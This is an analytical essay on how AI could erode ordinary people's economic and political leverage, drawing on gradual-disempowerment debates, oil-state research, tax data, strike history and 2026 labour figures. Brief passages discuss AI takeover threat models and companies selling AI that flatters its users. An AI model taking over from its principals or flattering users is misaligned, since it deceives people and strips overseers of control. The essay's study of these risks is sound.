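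### Neglect by people who stay in power

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict a similar loss for ordinary people, but concentrate on the incentives of those who remain powerful. Companies would first stop hiring at entry level and then lay off people at progressively higher levels. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". At an early stage, for example, beginners could no longer enter accountancy. Capital, natural resources and control over AI would come to matter far more than human talent, and social mobility would stop. States and companies would then lose their incentive to invest in regular people, much as some governments with oil income do.

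The predicted harm is neglect. A government might stop funding schools or hospitals because it gained nothing from them, without wanting to harm anyone. Drago and Laine expect the process to disempower "the vast majority of humanity", whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that even presidents and chief executives could lose control. Drago and Laine deny that this future is inevitable. They want to protect the world against AI catastrophes without centralising control, spread AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthen democratic institutions.

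One reader objected that economic incentives usually act slowly, so people would be more likely to lose control through a coup, propaganda or lobbying that used AI. Drago and Laine replied that competitive pressures can go unnoticed for years and then reshape states quickly in a crisis, as they did in the world wars. They added that leaders who saw where the incentives were heading might act before competition forced them to. They also argued that coups and lobbying would become much easier once people no longer had an economic role. If they are right, lost leverage would contribute to those other dangers, and the reader was wrong to treat it as a separate and lesser one. Drago and Laine did not offer evidence of how large the contribution would be.

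### Would anyone stay in charge?

Tom Davidson, who has also written about AI-enabled coups, set out the main objection to the idea that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, he agrees that states lose an incentive to look after their citizens once the citizens' labour has no economic value. But he expects this to concentrate power among a fairly small number of capital owners, business executives and government officials, and he sees little reason for those people to lose it too.

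Davidson thinks that dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, meaning that they did what these people wanted, these people could ask them for truthful advice and would learn that they were about to lose control. Because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, they should be able to agree on limits to their competition. Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

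Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. Companies might sell AI that flatters its users, because truthful systems would make the companies look bad. Governments might prefer flattery too, and rival countries might be unable to verify each other's promises. Hundreds of people might have to cooperate. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely.

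Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's notes that formal power does not always bring real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name. Its predecessors began collecting customs around the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in what they charged and could use the money himself. Today the king has almost no such power. Kulveit thinks the head of a large institution is often more its servant than its master, and he expects a government's AI to serve the institution.

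Davidson illustrated the choice with an American president. If the government's AI served the state as a whole, human officials might end up approving decisions they had not really made. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why the officials in the first case would not foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

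Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the monarchy example. Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and the French later executed Louis XVI, which gave the remaining kings a reason to compromise. On this reading, kings lost power to people who could threaten them, rather than through quiet drift. For the comparison to hold, AI would need similar means of making threats, which sounds more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment.

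Part of the disagreement is over what counts as "misaligned". Kulveit thinks everyone could still lose power if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts without egregiously bad results. He agrees that the problem goes away if an aligned AI has to carry out what humanity would want after careful reflection. A co-author argued that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stayed rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then took over. Rivals would feel pressure to accept similar bargains to keep up. The co-author also expected safer systems to perform worse, so competition would discourage people from using them even if available.

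Davidson's objection seems strongest for the early years of automation, when the people in charge would still understand what they had delegated and could take it back. It is weaker over several generations, because their successors would inherit systems that no living person had designed. But neither he nor Kulveit has data on how quickly people with formal control would lose actual control, and Davidson's ten-to-one ratio is a personal estimate.

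### Resistance, and what majorities can do now

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička questions whether the public would let any of this happen quietly. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and treat people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when crowds destroyed threshing machines. He adds that workers who lose their jobs to AI are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. He expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and those it has pushed aside.

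Jedlička also doubts that all countries would follow the same path. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval set off by people's expectation of very advanced AI. It might happen before the technology exists, and it may redirect or stop the technology's development.

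Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised resistance, and that what they do say is mostly about how AI could suppress it. But resistance shows only that people notice a harm and demand a remedy, not that they can get one. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order and that his framework does not make complete predictions. He also notes that the direct effects of the Luddite and Swing protests were often short-lived.

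In the simple model, anger raises the chance that people act together, but the ruler's expected loss also depends on how much he needs them. If he would lose 4 by granting a remedy and only 2 if everyone stopped cooperating, he can ignore the demand even when he is certain that everyone will stop. Resistance is therefore likely to achieve more while employers and governments still need people's work. A backlash of the kind Jedlička describes could change the outcome if it came early, but might not after full automation.

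Differences between countries might not last either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that states which give up some of AI's economic benefits to preserve human influence could fall behind, which would leave the strongest economies in the countries where people have the least power.

Another objection is that people have little control to lose. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a data centre, legal protections and procedures could stop them, and even a very large majority could not force it quickly. Some companies already ignore laws, and wealth already buys influence, so it is unclear what AI would add.

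One answer is that a large majority can get a law passed if its members care enough to vote on the issue. When a majority fails, it is often because its members have less power than their opponents, and AI could widen that gap. Still, the objection corrects an exaggeration. People today have only slow and partial means of getting a remedy, so any loss should be judged against those, not against an imagined time when the public got whatever it wanted.

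### What the dispute changes for an ordinary citizen

People who hold no high office and own no AI company lose leverage in both outcomes. Davidson's reasoning implies that, in the country with the automated housing system, a few people at the top could grant a right of appeal immediately but would not need to. On Kulveit's view, the minister might want to grant it but be unable to change the system, or might rely for advice on AI that was part of the same system.

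The difference affects what residents could try. If a small group still held power, they could appeal to its members' consciences, support a rival within it or hope a court could restrain them. If nobody held power, persuading the minister would not be enough, and people would first have to regain control of the system that made the decisions.

Either outcome could leave residents comfortable or poor. One commenter who defended Kulveit and colleagues thought a few very rich people or governments could easily keep humanity alive with a small part of their wealth, provided the population grew slowly. He doubted they would all choose to, since some might prefer to use the resources for something else. Residents could not make them reconsider.

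## Tax dependence and the evidence from oil states

A few dozen governments already get much of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work, and political scientists have studied them since about 1970. Their history is the closest available test of the claim that a state that can fund itself without its people will be less attentive to them.

### Why a ruler might trade power for taxes

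Taxes are hard to collect from people who don't want to pay. They can hide their income, move away or delay payment, and using soldiers to collect the taxes costs the ruler money. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) draws on historians and political scientists who think that people in early modern England and France began to demand representation because their kings were trying to raise taxes.

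A king may raise more money by giving his merchants a say over taxes. Suppose he demands 100 a year from them by force. They hide half of it and collection costs him 20, so he keeps 30. If he instead lets an assembly of merchants approve taxes and inspect his accounts, they may grant him only 60, but they pay 55 of it and collection costs 5, so he keeps 50. The assembly is therefore worth 20 a year to him. If he then finds a silver mine that yields 500 a year, closing the assembly would reduce his income only from 550 to 530.

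The bargain favours whoever can most easily avoid paying. A merchant should get better terms than a farmer because he can ship his wealth elsewhere, while the farmer can't move his field. A ruler may therefore grant representation only to the taxpayers he most needs to please.

In parts of the Gulf, oil seems to have had the same effect as the silver mine. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that the governments of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their traditional merchants after the discovery of oil. He also cites a study of Jordan, where pressure for representation grew in the 1980s after foreign aid and money from workers abroad had fallen. But John Waterbury, another specialist on the region, saw little evidence that taxes there had ever led people to demand that governments account for their spending. In his view, heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside,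 but not pressure for democracy.

Taxes might also work by making people care more about what the government does. Ross's version of the argument is closer to this, since he suggests that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say. Much of the evidence on oil states cannot distinguish a population that never asks for a remedy from one that asks and is refused.

### How much revenue depends on work

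VATupdate's *Sources of Government Revenue in the OECD 2024* (2024) reports averages from the Tax Foundation, an American research group, for the OECD's mostly rich member countries. The right-hand column, added here, shows what each tax depends on.

| Tax | Share of tax revenue | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 31.6% | Household spending, much of it out of wages |
| Social insurance | 25.2% | Mostly wages |
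| Individual income | 23.6% | Mostly wages, with some pensions and investment income |
| Corporate income | 11.8% | Company profits |
| Property | 5.4% | Land, buildings and other wealth |

Social insurance and individual income taxes together bring in 48.8% of these governments' tax revenue, and most of that comes from work. The governments would also lose some consumption tax revenue if people had no wages to spend.

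The tax mix was changing before AI could have had much effect on it. According to the Tax Foundation's *OECD Tax Revenue by Country 2024*, the share of revenue from individual income taxes has fallen by 6.3 percentage points since 1990, while the share from social insurance taxes has risen by 1.9 points. The corporate share has also risen, partly because 14 more countries have joined the OECD since 1994. The corporate share is larger worldwide. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026), which reports on OECD statistics, puts the average across 135 jurisdictions at 17.3% in 2023, up from 12.3% in 2000.

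AI could shift tax revenue further towards profits. Suppose a firm pays its clerks $100 million a year, on which the government collects $35 million in income tax and social contributions. The firm replaces them with an AI system that costs $60 million a year. Its profits rise by $40 million, and the government collects $8.4 million of that at a corporate tax rate of 21%. If the AI supplier makes a $30 million profit on the sale and pays tax in the same country, the government collects another $6.3 million. If the supplier books its profit abroad, the government collects only the $8.4 million, about a quarter of the original revenue.

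Booking profits abroad is not difficult for this kind of business. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of a tax on AI use, point out that multinational companies can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The paper also gives a formula, from the economists Korinek and Lockwood, for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

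$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is the share of national income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 (an illustrative value) and capital gets 40% of income, roughly as in the United States today, labour taxes could raise up to 46% of GDP. If capital gets 80%, the maximum falls to 18%.

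The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* puts average tax revenue across its member countries at 34.1% of GDP in 2024. Taxes on work supply about half of that, or 17% of GDP. If workers' share of income fell to a fifth, governments could in theory still raise today's amount from labour, but they would have to take about 85% of wages. The practical limit would therefore come well before workers' share fell that far. Until that limit, governments might depend more on each remaining worker than they do now.

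### What Ross found

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970. A rentier state gets most of its income from sources that don't depend on its citizens' work, such as oil. Hazem Beblawi later added that only a few people in such a state generate this income, while most only distribute or use it. A heavily automated economy might fit that description fairly well.

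Scholars of the Middle East developed the idea through studies of single countries. It was hard to test this way because nearly all the governments they studied were authoritarian, with or without much oil. Ross assembled data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test it worldwide. He rated each country's government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He estimated how that reliance related to democracy five years later, after allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been to begin with.

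Countries that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic. He estimated that relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. A new oil field did more harm in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, the estimated drop from a field producing $10 billion a year was 0.93 points if the average income was $800 and 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private owners.

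Ross considered three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to complain. They can also pay for more repression. Finally, oil may make a country rich without creating the educated, specialised workforce that gained bargaining power against elites elsewhere. Only some of these explanations are about leverage, because low taxes and generous spending might leave people content, whereas repression leaves them wanting change as much as ever.

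Ross's test partly supported the tax explanation. Countries that relied more on taxes were more democratic, and including taxes in the calculation reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Including government spending reduced it by 7%, and including military spending reduced it by 6%. But the tax effect disappeared when Ross allowed two or three years for it to show, and he concluded that people react to a tax increase immediately or not at all. That looks more like anger over a new tax than a lasting bargain between a state and its taxpayers.

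Ross's tax result also cannot show what would happen if AI moved the tax burden from workers to corporations. His measure counts taxes on sales, personal income and company profits together, so it would stay the same even if a country's entire tax burden moved this way.

He also acknowledged in a footnote that oil stopped being statistically significant when he used fixed effects. This method compares each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of its permanent features, such as geography or colonial past. Some countries may therefore have had both oil and dictators for unrelated reasons.

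### The argument over when the effect began

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, thought that the usual datasets were too short and that hidden differences between countries had misled earlier researchers. They used figures going back as far as 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, eight showed less democracy with more resource income, 19 showed more, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical models, which covered up to 163 countries, also produced no evidence that resource income made countries less democratic.

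Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's models on the same data and reached a different conclusion. Most of the two centuries of data contained little evidence about oil's effects, because no country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918 and only four did in 1949. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had mostly compared oil countries with their own past. Many oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more.

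From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate, 1.74% and 1.67% a year respectively. From 1981 to 2002, the rate rose to 3.70% for countries without oil but was 1.56% for those with it. Over those 22 years, these rates imply about a 56% chance of becoming democratic for a country without oil and about 29% for one with it. The gap was wider for major producers, whose yearly rate was 0.74%, compared with 3.51% for other countries.

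The rate at which oil producers became democracies had barely changed, while democracy spread faster in the rest of the world. Andersen and Ross argue that the gap opened because oil producers' governments had only recently gained control of oil profits. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Over the following decade, governments renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the state's share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

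If Andersen and Ross are right, a valuable resource does little to protect an autocrat while foreign companies take most of the income from it, so he has to control that income himself. They say they cannot prove this without better data on nationalisation, and other things were also changing around 1980, including oil prices. The effect they estimate is modest, with oil explaining about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984, or 4.5% if it matters only in autocracies.

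### A worldwide pattern or a regional one

The finding looked fairly secure by the time of *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the field. One analysis had combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a nontrivial, robust negative effect of oil on democracy. Some newer studies found it even with fixed effects. Ross also observed that no country with high oil income had successfully become democratic since 1960.

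In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Smith and Waldner argue that if oil protects autocracy, it does so almost entirely among the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the evidence suffers from survivorship bias. Larger neighbours might long ago have absorbed tiny sheikhdoms that had no oil or foreign protector, which would leave researchers with no oil-free sheikhdoms to compare with Qatar or Bahrain. After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner no longer find evidence of a resource curse. They think oil may even have helped some new democracies to last.

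Their counterexamples include Mexico and Indonesia, which produced a lot of oil under long dictatorships and became democratic around 2000. Latin American oil producers generally moved towards democracy. In Ross's own 2001 results, controlling for the Arabian Peninsula cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60%, although the effect remained statistically significant.

Part of this dispute is about how much oil a country needs before the theory should apply. Ross classes Mexico as a country with modest oil wealth per person, so its democratisation doesn't contradict his observation about countries with high oil income. But most of the countries with very high oil income are in the Middle East and North Africa, so it is hard to separate the effect of oil income from the effect of the region. The exceptions, such as Russia, Angola and Gabon, are too few to separate them.

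The safest reading for the leverage argument is that income from outside the population has probably helped some autocrats resist pressure for democracy, particularly in the Gulf, but has not made them secure. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money but lost power in 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, whom Smith and Waldner quote, attributed his fall partly to his lack of an independent social class as an ally. A ruler who no longer needs people's taxes may still need their support in other ways.

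### Norway, the Gulf and Equatorial Guinea

Norway was a democracy for decades before it found oil in the late 1960s. In 1995 its fuel exports came to 13.5% of GDP, higher than the figure Ross gives for Iran in 1983. Yet Ross saw no sign that oil had harmed democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. This is good evidence for the reply that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Norwegians went on working and paying taxes, so their government received oil income in addition to tax revenue.

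Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship when it began exporting oil in the 1990s, and it has remained one. Much of its population stayed poor while the ruling family became very rich. The Gulf monarchies were also authoritarian before they had oil money, but they have shared far more of it with their citizens.

Irwin and colleagues blur this distinction. They write that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, and that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty" because the state has no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ross's 2001 article set out to explain why the *high-income* states of the Arab Middle East had not become democratic, and he quotes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who remarked that Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies if wealth were enough. The theory of the rentier state also assumes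 generosity, since a ruler uses low taxes and public spending to keep people quiet. (Average income doesn't reveal how evenly a country shares its wealth, and the Gulf's many migrant workers are not citizens and get much less of it.)

The error matters because a Saudi citizen may have a comfortable income and no means of removing the government that provides it, much like the families in the imagined country with the automated housing system. The experience of the Gulf states suggests that people without leverage may prosper for decades, as long as their rulers find generosity affordable and useful, so they can't rely on poverty to reveal the problem.

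Most of the countries likely to adopt AI early are democracies with taxpaying citizens, so Norway might be a more relevant comparison than Saudi Arabia. The evidence on oil in existing democracies is unsettled, and there are few oil-rich democracies to study. Ross's 2013 review describes some studies in which oil made democracies more stable, others in which it made no difference, and a few in which it contributed to their breakdown in poorer countries.

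Ross cites studies of local or state governments in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, all of which found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, when municipalities received more money from the federal government, less educated candidates ran for mayor and auditors uncovered more corruption. Another Brazilian study found that oil money gave incumbents a large advantage at the next election, but only in the short run. People in these places could still vote, but money that local taxpayers hadn't supplied seems to have made elections a little less effective as a check on officials.

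### Why AI income may differ from oil income

An oil field can't be moved, so a government can seize it easily. Almost every oil exporter in the developing world took over foreign companies' assets in the 1960s and 1970s. An AI company's most valuable assets are its models, its chips and the people who know how to improve them, and some of these can move. Data centres are harder to relocate, but a seized data centre might soon lose most of its value if the government couldn't get new chips and models.

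Private ownership could therefore keep AI from funding states the way oil has. In Andersen and Ross's account, oil began to protect autocrats only after governments took the profits from the companies. If AI companies keep most of their profits, governments will lose taxes on work without gaining comparable income. They would be short of money and still need taxpayers, so they would have good reason to please anyone who could still pay.

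This would mainly be large companies. Large multinationals supplied an average of 47.1% of corporate tax revenue in 2022, up from 44.4% in 2017, according to OECD figures reported by the tax news site RegFollower. Governments that rely on taxing profits also have less predictable budgets. Colombia's tax revenue fell by 2.2% of GDP between 2023 and 2024, and lower corporate income tax revenue accounted for most of the fall, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*.

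An AI company is like the merchant with a ship in the example of the king and his merchants. It can offer a government revenue in return for influence over policy, and threaten to take that revenue elsewhere. The government would still have to bargain for tax revenue, but with AI companies rather than citizens. Irwin and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American-owned, and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese. The American and Chinese governments are therefore better placed than others to tax or nationalise AI companies, and the comparison with oil fits them best. A government that took over its leading AI companies might gain the kind of independence that Gulf rulers got from oil. Most other governments would have to negotiate with firms whose owners and assets were abroad.

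Irwin and colleagues would rely mainly on taxing consumption, which a company cannot avoid by moving its headquarters. This could solve much of the revenue problem but do little for people's leverage. If a government pays someone $100 in benefits and charges a 20% tax on whatever they buy, it gets about $17 back if they spend it all. Someone who stopped spending in protest would be withholding money the government had given them, whereas a worker who withholds tax on wages is withholding money the government did not supply.

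The drafters of a law requiring accountancy firms to train beginners would face the same difficulty. Suppose the law would cost the profession's main AI supplier $2 billion a year in lost sales, and the supplier pays $5 billion in tax. The supplier could threaten to book its profits in another country if parliament passed the law. The young people who wanted to become accountants could not make a comparable threat, because few of them would be paying any tax. They could still vote, so the government would have to weigh the risk of losing their votes against the risk of losing the $5 billion.

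## Strikes and the withdrawal of labour

Young people who cannot get into a profession pay little tax, so they have little to withhold from a government. People who already have jobs can strike. This is the most direct use of bargaining leverage, and its effect on an employer is fairly easy to calculate.

### How a strike puts pressure on an employer

A strike makes it expensive for an employer to refuse a demand. While the strike lasts, the employer saves the strikers' wages but loses the output they would have produced, and may have to pay for substitutes.

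Suppose an insurance company pays its 2,000 claims clerks a total of $500,000 a day for work worth $3 million a day. They strike for better terms, which would cost the company $30 million over several years. The table shows how long the strike would have to last to cost the company that much.

| Who does the clerks' work | Output lost per day | Wages saved | Cost of substitute | Net loss per day | Days to reach $30 million |
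|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3m | $0.5m | $0 | $2.5m | 12 |
| Temporary staff, who do half of it | $1.5m | $0.5m | $0.8m | $1.8m | 17 |
| AI that does 90% of it | $0.3m | $0.5m | $0.3m | $0.1m | 300 |
| AI that does 95% of it | $0.15m | $0.5m | $0.2m | A gain of $0.15m | Never |

If the clerks could manage without pay for 20 days, they would have a good chance of winning a strike against a company that had no substitute for them or only temporary staff. They could not outlast a company whose AI did 90% of their work, and if the AI did 95%, the company would save money every day they were on strike.

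How long the company can hold out also depends on its reserves. With $20 million in cash and no substitute for the striking workers, it might have to settle after eight days, even though conceding would cost more in the long run. The same cash would last 200 days if AI were doing 90% of the work.

### Replacement workers in the 1880s

Employers have long made this kind of calculation with human replacements. In *Pitting the Working Class against Itself*, Isaac, McKane and Jacobs (2022) analysed 4,528 strikes in 17 American states between 1881 and 1886, using records that federal agents compiled by interviewing both sides. Strikers won at least some of their demands in about 53% of the strikes.

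Employers brought in replacements in about 40% of strikes, and doing so lowered the strikers' chance of success by about 33 percentage points. This was the largest effect in the analysis, and it roughly cancelled out the combined benefit of high participation, union backing, financial support and action at several firms at once. Union backing alone raised the chance of success by about 14 points. The true effect of replacements could be smaller, because employers may have hired them mostly where strikers were already weak, although the analysis controls for wages and strike length.

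Strikers could sometimes win the replacements over. In 1881, foundry owners in Newark recruited 50 men from New York City, who found out on arrival that they were there to break a strike. They refused to work and demanded a day's pay for the journey. Distance also helped strikers. Employers used fewer replacements in remote mining regions, possibly because bringing people there was expensive.

The effect of replacement workers also depended on policing. In New York, where police attacked strikers and escorted replacements through picket lines, replacements reduced a strike's chance of success by about 35 percentage points, compared with about 21 in Chicago. Chicago's mayor had chosen police commanders who sympathised with labour, and the police sometimes stood back while crowds persuaded or frightened replacements into leaving.

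### What changes when the substitute is software

If an insurance company replaced strikers with an AI system running in a data centre in another state, a crowd outside its office could not stop the system from working. The strikers would need help from people further away, such as the engineers who maintain the system, who might not know about the strike. An employer also has to find human replacements and often train them, whereas it could take only hours to expand an AI system it already used.

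AI could give offices the kind of reserve against strikes that factories have long had. A carmaker that expects a strike can build up a stock of cars. An insurer can't process next month's claims in advance, but it could keep an AI system on standby to process them during a strike.

Automation could raise or lower what a strike costs the employer. Suppose the insurer automates 90% of the work and keeps 200 clerks, who must approve every batch of payments. If they strike, the company still loses $3 million a day but saves only $50,000 in wages, so each day costs it more than when all 2,000 clerks walked out. The smaller group is also easier to organise. Partial automation can therefore leave the other 1,800 clerks with no work to withhold but increase the leverage of those who remain, at least until AI can approve the payments too.

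Some limits on substitution are legal rather than technical. If the law requires a qualified person to sign a company's audit, an accountancy firm can't replace striking auditors with software, however good it is. The firm might lobby to change the law, but it could hardly do so in the middle of a strike.

A substitute can weaken the threat of a strike before it replaces anyone. If the insurer tested an AI system alongside its clerks for a month and found that it handled 90% of claims correctly, both sides would know at the next pay talks that a strike would do the insurer little harm. The clerks would probably settle for less without striking, so strike statistics would not show the change. The clerks may even have helped create the substitute, since a company can train such a system on their past decisions.

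A strike's chance of success also depends on what the workers demand. Isaac and colleagues found that strikes over union recognition, work rules or support for other strikers failed more often than strikes over pay. They had expected this because such demands challenge the employer's control of production. A demand to limit the use of AI also challenges that control, as would a demand that accounting firms train beginners again. Established accountants who went on strike for that training would also be taking the risk mainly for other people.

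### Workers and the spread of democracy

Correcting a structural harm usually requires changing government policy, so leverage over one employer is not enough. The best evidence that workers can force political change comes from studies of movements against undemocratic governments.

*Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig 2019) examines the social make-up of opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than other movements did, and democracy was also less common where there was no mass movement. This result held up well against other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. The relationship was stronger in urban societies and in recent decades.

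In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), an account of the work for general readers, the three researchers point out that industrial workers can coordinate through unions, social democratic parties and international labour networks. The workers' success may therefore owe as much to organisation as to the economic damage they could do. Peasant-led movements rarely brought democratic reform, even though many governments depended heavily on farming. The researchers suggest that peasants may have lacked either the power to change the regime or the wish to make it democratic.

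In *Manufacturing Dissent*, Butcher and Svensson (2016) argue that such movements are more feasible when large social networks and the state depend on each other economically, as they do where the economy relies on organised labour. Using worldwide data on campaigns from 1960 to 2006 and data on major African protests from 1990 to 2009, they found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to start in countries where manufacturing made up more of GDP. Peace Science Digest's summary of the article reports an increase of roughly 15% in Africa, but attributes it to "the slightest increase in manufacturing" without giving the size of that increase, so the figure is only a rough guide. The study did not examine whether the campaigns succeeded.

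*Striking it Free?* (2017) examines whether protest campaigns succeed, and argues that unions give them leverage because the state partly depends on the networks unions belong to. When national trade unions took part, campaigns were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail, and more likely to lead to democracy afterwards. Larger campaigns also had more short-term success, but size had no robust connection with failure or later democracy. This suggests that who protests matters as well as how many, though unions may also prefer to join campaigns that are already going well.

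A more recent study, *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026), makes these findings harder to apply to the future. It examined mass mobilisation and transitions to democracy between 1900 and 2019. Mobilisation made a transition detectably more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, with the strongest effect in the late 1990s. For most of the twentieth century, mass movements did make autocrats more likely to lose office, but this effect also disappeared after 2010.

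Dahl and colleagues could not explain the decline by where the movements took place, what they were like or how governments repressed them. They think the incentives of rulers and elites, and changes in the international environment, may explain it better. AI is an unlikely cause, because the decline began before AI could do much office work. People may therefore already have been less able to force political change when AI began to affect their jobs.

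The research on workers is still some of the best evidence that leverage can benefit people who don't hold it. When industrial workers helped to win elections, people outside their unions gained them too. But a movement of unemployed people in an automated economy would have neither the workplaces where those workers organised nor the output they could stop. Historical studies can't show which loss would matter more.

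### What Hollywood's writers won and kept

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, was among the first to strike over AI. Its 2023 strike halted production for nearly five months, according to LPM's *Writers union votes to ratify contract ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes* (2023). The resulting contract raised pay and set rules for AI use, and 99% of the members who voted approved it. Ramamurti, in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, writes that the contract prevents studios from requiring writers to use AI, or from using it to generate original material in their place.

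The writers won these terms when AI could help write scripts but could not replace human writers. They had leverage because the studios needed new scripts and could not get enough usable ones elsewhere.

The contract expired in May 2026, when AI was far more capable. Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides reached a new agreement within weeks and without a strike. According to the WGA's summary, the new contract preserves all the AI protections from 2023 and also requires studios to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then request a discussion, which may cover payment to the writers, but the summary mentions no right to be paid or to block the deal.

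The 2023 terms held, but the new term is fairly weak, since it gives writers only information and a discussion. It covers the use of their own scripts to build a possible substitute for them, which may be the most important issue for their future leverage.

The writers did better on money. The studios agreed to put an estimated $280 million in new contributions into the writers' health fund over four years, even though the industry had been shrinking and had fewer jobs. But members will pay higher premiums and face stricter eligibility rules. Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) reports that members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456.

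It is hard to tell how much leverage the writers had in the settlement. The studios may have conceded quickly because they remembered the 2023 strike, in which case the threat of another was enough. Or the writers may have accepted modest terms on AI because a shrinking industry had made them cautious. The contract protects them until it expires in May 2030, but AI may be much better at writing scripts by the next full negotiation.

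### Where displacement stands in late 2026

American workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The government had first put the second quarter's share even lower, at 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), but later revised it upwards. The labour share index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell by 1.6% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, equivalent to about 0.9 percentage points of output.

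A broader measure shows a similar pattern. *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (Main Street Independent, 2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of all American income went to workers' pay and benefits. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues called the labour share remarkably stable, which is now harder to defend.

But these figures don't show that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. In the third quarter, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours worked by 0.1%, so firms produced more with about the same labour. According to the Tribune, layoffs in September were little changed at 1.6 million, while 3.4 million people quit their jobs, more than in August. People are usually more willing to quit when they expect to find other work.

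The clearest sign of displacement is still the 19% employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. They did not show that AI caused the gap, and they found no displacement across the whole economy. The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring, and beginners who are never hired cannot strike, so even a small effect falls on people with little means of resisting it.

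Some forecasts are much more dramatic. *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an article in In These Times, describes three scenarios that Anthropic published in 2026. In the most extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and nearly one in five knowledge workers loses their job. It starts from 60% because it counts workers' income differently from the official figures above. This scenario describes what could happen if AI surpassed people at most office work, and the other two are milder.

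Nobody has yet observed a general loss of labour leverage, and the falling labour share is only weak evidence of one. Better evidence would come from strikes in which employers used AI to keep operating, or from pay settlements that worsened in occupations where AI had become a good substitute for workers but employment had not fallen.

### Staff at the AI companies

The people who build AI may be the best current test of labour's bargaining leverage, because their employers compete for their skills while also trying hard to automate their work. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

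In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for the industry to pace its development, and the company committed to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The timing doesn't prove the letter persuaded him, and outside evaluation is not a slowdown. The signatories made a demand without withdrawing their labour, so the letter is weak evidence of what the companies would concede if a thousand of their staff stopped work.

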